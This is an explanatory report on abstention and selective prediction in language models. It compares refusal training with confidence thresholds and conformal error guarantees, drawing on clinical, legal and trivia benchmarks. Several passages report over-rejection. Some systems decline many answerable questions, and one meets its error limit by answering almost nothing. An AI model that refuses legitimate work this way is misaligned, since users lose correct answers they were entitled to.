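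Zhang and colleagues call their alternative TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then used a simple probe as the confidence score. The table gives the average selective risk. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is the same for all three systems within a row but differs between rows.

| Method trained to decline | Its selective risk | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
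|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, declining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, declining earns +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the untrained starting model.

TAPS lost ten of its 27 comparisons with TruthRL, all on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Five of the losses were on TriviaQA, four on PopQA and one on Natural Questions. The largest was with Llama on PopQA, where the risk was 30.8% with TAPS and 27.9% with TruthRL, and the smallest was 0.04 points. On these two models, the average risk was 0.3 points higher with TAPS. On Qwen3-8B, TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.05 points, so its overall advantage of 1.5 points comes entirely from this model. Qwen3-8B is the newest of the three and the only one built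 to reason at length before answering. TAPS may suit such models better, but one model is too few to establish this.

Using semantic entropy instead of the probe reduced the average advantage over TruthRL to 0.17 points. Semantic entropy would have turned the two PopQA losses on Qwen2.5-7B into wins, but a developer couldn't have known that before testing.

Training for accuracy can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but on Llama it often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who fine-tunes a model should recheck its confidence score and refit any probe before reusing an old threshold.

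Training a model to decline may still help a system that answers only a few questions. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL's answers on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA.

### A separate model to check the answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also compares training a model, Qwen3-14B, to decline with checking its answers. The utility score depends on the requested threshold. At 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining earns nothing.

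The checker, called a selector, was a second copy of the model. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The selector learned from these 8,000 examples to judge whether an answer was right, given only the question and the answer. The researchers then recalibrated the selector's score on 500 other questions and compared it with the original model's recalibrated P(True) score.

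The selector raised TriviaQA coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The results at the two thresholds were quite different.

| Questions | Threshold | P(True): coverage | P(True): risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 23% | 41% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 21% | 11% |
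| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% | 63% | 15% | 46% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4% | 34% |

At 0.65, the two methods had almost the same coverage on TriviaQA, so the lower risk shows that the selector chose better. Nearly all of the coverage gain came at 0.85, where the recalibrated P(True) score was almost never high enough to release an answer.

Fitting a new curve to P(True) with the same 8,000 examples left the average score at 0.024 points per question, while the selector scored 0.042. The selector's advantage must therefore come from learning to use the content of the question and answer, which a curve fitted to P(True) alone can't do.

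Training the answering model to decline gave no reliable improvement. The researchers tried four versions of reinforcement learning with three runs each, and the best version averaged 0.009 points per question. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered its coverage by only about two percentage points. One difficulty is that when every attempt at a question gives an answer, raising the threshold lowers each reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs. The reinforcement learning runs used a different training recipe from TruthRL, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't work.

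### When the questions change

On NQ-Open, the selector did slightly worse than rejecting every question because too many of the answers it released were wrong. For the selector to earn points, the share of these answers that were correct had to exceed the threshold, but only 54% were correct at a threshold of 0.65 and 66% at 0.85. On TriviaQA, 84% and 89% were correct.

The selector, trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, but its probabilities were too high. A score of 0.85, for example, no longer meant an 85% chance that the answer was correct.

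Grading errors explain part of the poor result. After the researchers corrected the grades of the answers they had reviewed by hand, the selector's average score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that included zero. The selector may therefore be about as good as rejecting every question, but there is no evidence that it is better.

A hospital that tuned its threshold on exam questions could have the same problem with patient records. A few hundred marked records would let the hospital recalibrate the score or choose a new threshold. The study kept its TriviaQA calibration for NQ-Open, so it doesn't show how much either change would have helped there.

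### Questions with no right answer

Some questions can't be answered because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions from twenty datasets. It found that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining, as Demir notes in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). This is probably because such training mostly uses answerable questions, so there is little to gain from declining.

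Newer models still have trouble declining to answer, as GPT-5 did in the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. Demir tested a similar problem in law, where a missing answer can lead a lawyer to cite the wrong case.

The test used CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) belongs with the citation. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 items and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Four of the ten models were decision models like GLiDE, which give a probability for each listed option. The other six were general language models, nearly all set to reason as little as possible. The table shows seven of the ten models.

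| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | language model | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | language model | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | language model | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | language model | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | decision model | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
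| d1-ultra | decision model | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | decision model | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |

High accuracy on the original test didn't guarantee good refusals. Gemini and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate when a correct holding was always available, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding much more often when no correct one was available. Jev picked the fewest wrong holdings, but rejected a quarter of the items it should have answered.

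In a pilot with 1,000 randomly chosen items, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct holding, and its confidence in those picks averaged 0.91. A threshold of 0.8 would probably have let most of these wrong picks through. A threshold of 0.90 reduced them to about the level Demir got by using a decision model to veto answers, but an operator would need marked examples to know that the threshold had to be that high.

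The decision models' thresholds are easier to adjust because the models give "none of these" its own probability. By default, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the items with no correct holding. With its threshold for "none" lowered so that it wrongly rejected the same share of the other items as Gemini (4.2%), it recognised 57.7%, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

Requiring two models to agree also helped. On the items not used for tuning, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time and an unnecessary rejection 3.0% of the time. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary rejections rose to 12.7%. This trade-off is worthwhile when a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a lawyer, which is nearly always the case.

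Demir lists an affiliation with the University at Albany and none with the models' developers. The paper has no statement about funding or competing interests, so other ties are possible.

Replacing a holding also tests only one way for a legal authority to be missing. A model that detects a mismatched holding may not detect that a case has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist.

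### What makes a default safe

Taking no action is a safe default only when it does less harm than the errors it prevents. If an AI agent declines to renew a prescription for a chronic condition, for example, the patient may run out of the drug, so declining is reasonably safe only if a clinician sees the request in time.

A default for rejected cases can also amount to an answer. Suppose the hospital audits 1,000 records, of which 100 contain a kidney injury. The system rejects 200 records, including 40 of the injuries, and gets all the others right. Recording the rejected cases as "no injury" would give a rate of 6%. Leaving them out would give 60 injuries in 800 records, or 7.5%. Both rates are too low, since the true rate is 10%, and the gap is this large because the injuries are concentrated among the difficult records that the system rejects.

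A safer default is to mark the 200 records as undecided and report their number. The hospital would then know only that the rate is between 6% and 26%, but a doctor could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the undecided records.

In the legal test, "none of these" means that none of the five listed holdings fits. A lawyer could easily read it as meaning that no authority supports the argument, and drop a good point. A message such as "no match among these five cases" is harder to misread and prompts the lawyer to keep looking.

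### The cost of rejecting too often

When a system rejects a question, the user loses the value of a right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TruthRL's starting model would have correctly answered about one in six of the questions that TruthRL declined. This loss is small if errors are serious, but the average is of little help in deciding whether the system should reject slightly more or slightly fewer questions, because that depends on the answers near the threshold.

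In the leaderboard results from Allahyar and colleagues, raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 withheld another 8.2% of the answers, and about 33% of these were wrong. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 withheld a further 11.9%, of which only about 16% were wrong. If an operator considers a wrong answer as bad as five rejections, withholding more answers is worthwhile only if more than 20% of them are wrong. That operator should raise the threshold to 0.8 but not to 0.9.

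The harm from wrong rejections also depends on how common impossible questions are. In the legal test, 31% of the items had no correct holding, and about 55% of Jev's rejections were justified. If only 5% of a law firm's questions lacked a correct holding and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of Jev's rejections would be justified, compared with 56% of pplx-decider's. A lawyer who finds that seven out of eight rejections are wrong may start ignoring them all, and so lose the protection they were meant to provide.

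An operator can check for this by having someone grade a random sample of the withheld answers. This is easy with an outside threshold, because the system has already drafted an answer to every question. A model trained to write "I don't know" leaves no draft to grade, so the operator first has to make it answer the questions it declined.

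## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a doctor checks 20 kidney verdicts that scored above the hospital's threshold of 0.8 and finds them all correct. A system that gets 10% of its accepted answers wrong would still pass this check about 12% of the time, so the hospital has to work out how high the true error rate could be before promising a low one.

### How many graded answers a guarantee takes

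If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors among n accepted answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 5%, this chance falls below 5% once n reaches 59. So if a doctor grades 59 accepted answers and finds no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error. The upper limit on the error rate after n answers without an error is about 3/n.

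The exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, extends this to samples with errors. After k errors among n accepted answers, the upper limit is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors is δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The table shows how many accepted answers a doctor has to grade.

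| Errors found | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The observed error rate has to be well below the limit. Five errors among 208 accepted answers is a rate of 2.4%, but it supports a limit of only 5%. If the system accepts 40% of questions, it has to process about 520 to produce 208 answers.

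Looser bounds can require many more answers to guarantee the same error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives both the exact bound and Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. After 59 error-free answers, the exact bound is 5% and Hoeffding's is 16%. Hoeffding's bound takes 600 error-free answers to reach 5%.

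### Trying several thresholds

The calculation assumes the hospital chose its threshold before looking at the grades. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which requires 117 error-free answers for a 5% limit and 597 for a 1% limit.

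The hospital can also test the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. It can then end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, so this method needs no correction for multiple tests. However, the strictest thresholds accept few answers, so the search may fail immediately for lack of data.

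The bound also holds for rules with more than one threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves this for a pair of thresholds that determine which answers a system accepts, as long as the operator fixes both in advance.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show what can happen without a correction for trying many thresholds. They tried 100 thresholds on school science questions and kept the most permissive one that passed a test, at 95% confidence, for an error rate of at most 10%. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits of the data. The uncorrected search, together with chance variation among the test questions, is a more likely cause than the small size of the calibration set (the graded questions used to choose the threshold).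 They attribute the result to that small size, but the exact bound is valid at any sample size.

### Three promises that sound alike

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one stage of a cascade releases answers to 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Over all 100 questions, the chance that an answer is both released and wrong is 2%, but the error rate among released answers, or selective risk, is 20%. A hospital told "2%" could easily think that 98% of the answers it sees are right.

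A guarantee can also apply to sets of answers. For a difficult record, a system might output the set "yes or indeterminate", with a guarantee that 95% of all its sets contain the right verdict. The error rate can still be much higher than 5% among sets with only one verdict, which a hospital would most like to use. If 200 of 1,000 records produce a single verdict, all 50 sets that omit the right verdict could be among them, and 25% of the single verdicts would be wrong.

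### Conformal risk control, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a simple method for limiting an average loss. To use it for answers that are both released and wrong, with a limit of 5%, the hospital would:

1. have a doctor mark the model's answers to 99 past questions
2. count, for each threshold, the wrong answers that scored above it
3. add 1 to each count and divide by 100, one more than the number of questions
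4. choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 5%, which here means at most four released errors.

Adding 1 counts the next question as a released error, which is the worst case. If the next question comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to be in any position among the 100, so the chance that it produces a released error is at most 5% on average.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average is over both the next question and the choice of calibration questions. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the hospital's own threshold meets the limit. If the model makes plenty of errors and no two scores are equal, about 44% of 99-question calibration sets would give a threshold with a true rate above 5%. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the hospital could allow only one released error among its 99 questions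 instead of four.

The method requires a loss that never rises when the threshold does. The chance that an answer is both released and wrong meets this condition. So does the chance that a set misses the right answer, if the sets only grow as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among released answers doesn't meet it, as in the earlier example with ten answers, where withholding two more raised the rate from 17% to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount when the condition fails. Salem and colleagues also use the method's name for exact bounds on the error rate among released answers, which causes some confusion.

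### Correcting for an unstable threshold

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to losses that can rise with the threshold. The guarantee then depends on stability, meaning how far the threshold moves when someone removes one calibration question. For the error rate among released answers, the correction is

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

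where α is the limit and K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking. With a 10% limit, 499 calibration questions and an average K of 5, the correction is 1.8 percentage points.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that going from the average loss to the error rate requires dividing the correction by the share of answers released. If the system releases only 20% of its answers, the correction grows from 1.8 points to 9.

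The paper that introduces SC-LEC also gives an exact counterexample to an existing rule, which accepts as many answers as possible while the number of errors plus one is at most 20% of the number accepted. With 25 calibration questions from a constructed distribution, the rule's true error rate is 20.8%, above the 20% limit. SC-LEC first finds a threshold that is safe by a measurable margin, then uses new data to extend it by a limited number of places. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% error limit, this raised the share that Qwen2.5-32B answered from 67% to 78%, with an error rate of 7.8%.

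However, a simpler method, which tests each threshold and corrects for the number of tests, let the model answer more questions than SC-LEC did in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also stronger because it applies to the threshold the operator will use, while SC-LEC's applies to an average over calibration sets. A hospital should probably start with the simpler method.

### Certifying small models' stated confidence

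*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied the exact bound to 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions built around common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and stated its confidence as a number. For each of the 22 pairs of model and dataset, Shen calibrated on 200 questions and corrected for the number of thresholds.

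With a 20% limit on the error rate, only three combinations got a threshold.

| Model and questions | Share answered | Error rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% limit, none did, largely because the calibration sets are small. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions passes the 10% limit only if it makes at most 8 errors. Even the most accurate combination was wrong 8.2% of the time, which would mean about 16 errors in 200 questions.

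A failed test doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Gemma3-12B got no threshold for the science questions at the 20% limit, although it got only 10.8% of the test questions wrong when it answered all of them.

Shen also proves that temperature scaling can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. With this method, the model's calibration error can't fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the misconception questions, so its minimum error was 0.276, and the best temperature left an error of 0.283. Logistic scaling cut the error to 0.060, but the model still got no threshold, because its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

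### A guarantee for each group

A threshold set to limit the overall error rate can fail when hard questions become more common. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it when half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so it probably exceeded the limit by only a small amount in many of those trials. In these tests, each model's own confidence defined which questions were hard. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

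Their method, HG-CRC, sets a threshold for each group and a broader one for all questions, and divides δ by the number of groups. The system first checks a question against the threshold for its own group. If the question fails, the system tries the broader threshold, which HG-CRC calibrates only on questions that failed their group's threshold. The next table shows the results on science questions without a change in the mix.

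| Model | Answered, one threshold | Error rate | Answered, group thresholds | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

The error rates are far below the 10% limit, so the method withholds many more answers than it needs to. Its formal guarantee is also weaker than Salem and colleagues suggest, because they correct for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds they try in each group.

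A guarantee for every group takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence that all five patient groups have error rates below 5%, the hospital needs 90 error-free answers from each group, or 450 in total, instead of 59.

### Guarantees for routing

Routing guarantees often limit the harm from using a cheaper model, as the test behind CalibSFT's routing thresholds did. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) built a router that chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4 based only on the question. They limited the share of questions sent to Mixtral that it gets wrong but GPT-4 would have gotten right.

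On school maths, with a 30% limit on the share of questions sent to Mixtral that were harmful, the certified threshold sent 36.7% of questions, and 28.0% of those were harmful. A threshold tuned on past questions without a safety margin sent 59.6%, and 31.7% of those were harmful. A threshold tuned to just meet a limit on past questions can easily exceed it on new ones, but the 1.7-point excess here is only about one standard error on a single test set, so it is weak evidence against this particular threshold.

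The certified router cut costs by 87% on academic questions, but about 17% of those questions got a wrong answer that GPT-4 would have got right. It sent 90.3% of the academic questions to Mixtral, which made this kind of error on 19.1% of them, within the limit of 20%. Uddin and Bauer also tried every calibration score as a threshold and kept the lowest that passed. They did not correct for the number of tries, so their stated 90% confidence is too high.

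Sun and colleagues divide an error limit among the models in a cascade. Each question gets at most one accepted answer, so the chances of releasing a wrong answer at each stage add up to the overall chance. A hospital with a 5% limit could allow 2% at each of the first two models and 1% at the last. The method tests each stage on separate data and uses a fallback if any stage fails. In the main comparison, all three models passed on three question sets, but the overall limit allowed wrong answers to be released for up to 45% of all questions.

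### When the certificate concerns another model

A certificate can also compare a compressed model with the original. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) compressed 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by storing their weights with fewer bits. They asked when each compressed model could replace its original. Each decision was whether to accept or reject a piece of information extracted from a patient summary. They used 1,250 decisions for calibration and 1,250 for testing.

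The confidence score was the gap between the model's raw scores for "accept" and "reject". When the gap was too small, the decision went to the original model. With a 5% limit on disagreement, the 4-bit versions handled 82% to 100% of decisions themselves. At most 3.9% of those decisions differed from the original model's.

When the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected a case itself instead of passing it to the original model, its decision differed from the original's 17.4% of the time, which the overall figures did not show. Separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting solved this, but three of the models then had to pass every rejection to the original. Two of the three rejected too few cases to certify any threshold. With the study's corrections, each kind of decision needs at least 135 calibration cases, even if the compressed and original models never disagree.

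Lazem and Teahan set and tested these thresholds on the same data, so they also ran a stricter version on separate data. Its estimated resource use, measured in bits per weight, was 27% to 48% of the original model's, including the decisions passed to the original model. Compression also cut Qwen2.5-72B's peak memory from 146 to 43 gigabytes, which fits on one processor. The hospital still needs access to the original model for the decisions that the compressed one passes on.

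The certificate limits how often the compressed version disagrees with the original model, but it doesn't measure whether the original is right. If the original is wrong on 10% of the decisions that the compressed version handles, the compressed version could be wrong on as many as 15%. No clinician judged the decisions in this study. In a separate test against human labels for disease names, compression changed the F1 score by an average of 0.045, and the change was only weakly related to how often the two versions agreed.

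### When every answer agrees

Wang and colleagues found in *Unanimously Wrong* that even when all eight of their system's first answers to a US medical exam question agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the figure was 79.0%.

Their method, ProbeGuard, looks at how the agreement formed. When the first answers differ, the system retrieves evidence and asks again, and ProbeGuard scores how strongly the answers agree over all the rounds. If they never agree, the system abstains. For answers that agree from the start, ProbeGuard uses two other signals:

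- whether the conclusions of the eight explanations imply one another
- whether the answer survives after the system searches medical texts for evidence against it and asks all eight times again.

On three sets of medical questions, counter-evidence changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed no answers, so the model was responding to the evidence. But about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers stayed the same. On the US exam questions, the two signals together had an AUROC of 0.685. The search and second round of answers took a median of 114 seconds.

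With a 15% limit on the error rate, ProbeGuard could answer 55% of the unanimous questions, or about 32% of all the exam questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The calibration set was too small to certify answering every unanimous question, but doing so would also have met the limit, so a 10% limit is a better test of the signals. ProbeGuard could meet the 10% limit only after the researchers added more calibration questions, and it then answered 22% of the unanimous questions. A single threshold for unanimous and disputed questions together failed at every limit from 5% to 20%.

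### What every guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When Shen moved thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The error rate among released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of them, and adjusting the threshold during use didn't help. A monitor that checked every answer certified none of the 16, but it requires someone to keep grading answers.

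A threshold can fail when the system changes, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold to limit Qwen3-4B's error rate to 10%, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of questions. A hospital that changes its prompt or updates its model therefore has to recalibrate the threshold.

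The grades also have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of them at random, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 57%, because many correct answers now counted as errors. A grader that often accepts wrong answers would instead make an unsafe threshold look safe.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the error rate over many questions, not to any one patient. A limit on errors in the answers the model releases also doesn't cover mistakes by the doctor who receives the other cases.

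### Meeting a limit by answering almost nothing

A system can meet any limit on released errors by withholding every answer, and real systems can come close to doing so. With a 20% error limit on trivia questions, SC-LEC, the method from Wang and colleagues that extends a safe threshold, let Qwen2.5-7B answer only 0.4% of them.

Some withholding is unavoidable when a model's overall error rate μ is above the limit α. Kotte points out that the system then has to withhold at least

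(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers, even with a perfect ranking. If a model is wrong on 35.6% of questions and the limit is 10%, it has to withhold at least 28.4%. If it is wrong on 80.4%, as the models were on average on NQ-Open's web questions, it has to withhold 78.2%. A hospital can calculate this minimum from a small graded sample before building anything.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit. With strict limits, the best of three bounds certified only 80 of them. High error rates explain many of the failures, but the method of searching for a threshold may have added to them. The search started with thresholds that accepted as few as 20 answers and stopped at the first threshold that failed. The loosest of the three bounds needs 150 error-free answers to certify a 10% limit, so a search using it would have stopped immediately whenever the strictest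 threshold accepted fewer than 150.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a method for guaranteeing the error rate, the share of questions answered and the system's overall utility together. The hospital can do something similar with the exact bound. If its system accepts 120 of 400 calibration questions, the hospital can be 95% confident that the system will accept at least about 26% of future ones. For this guarantee and the one on the error rate to hold together with 95% confidence, the hospital has to split the 5% chance of being wrong between them.
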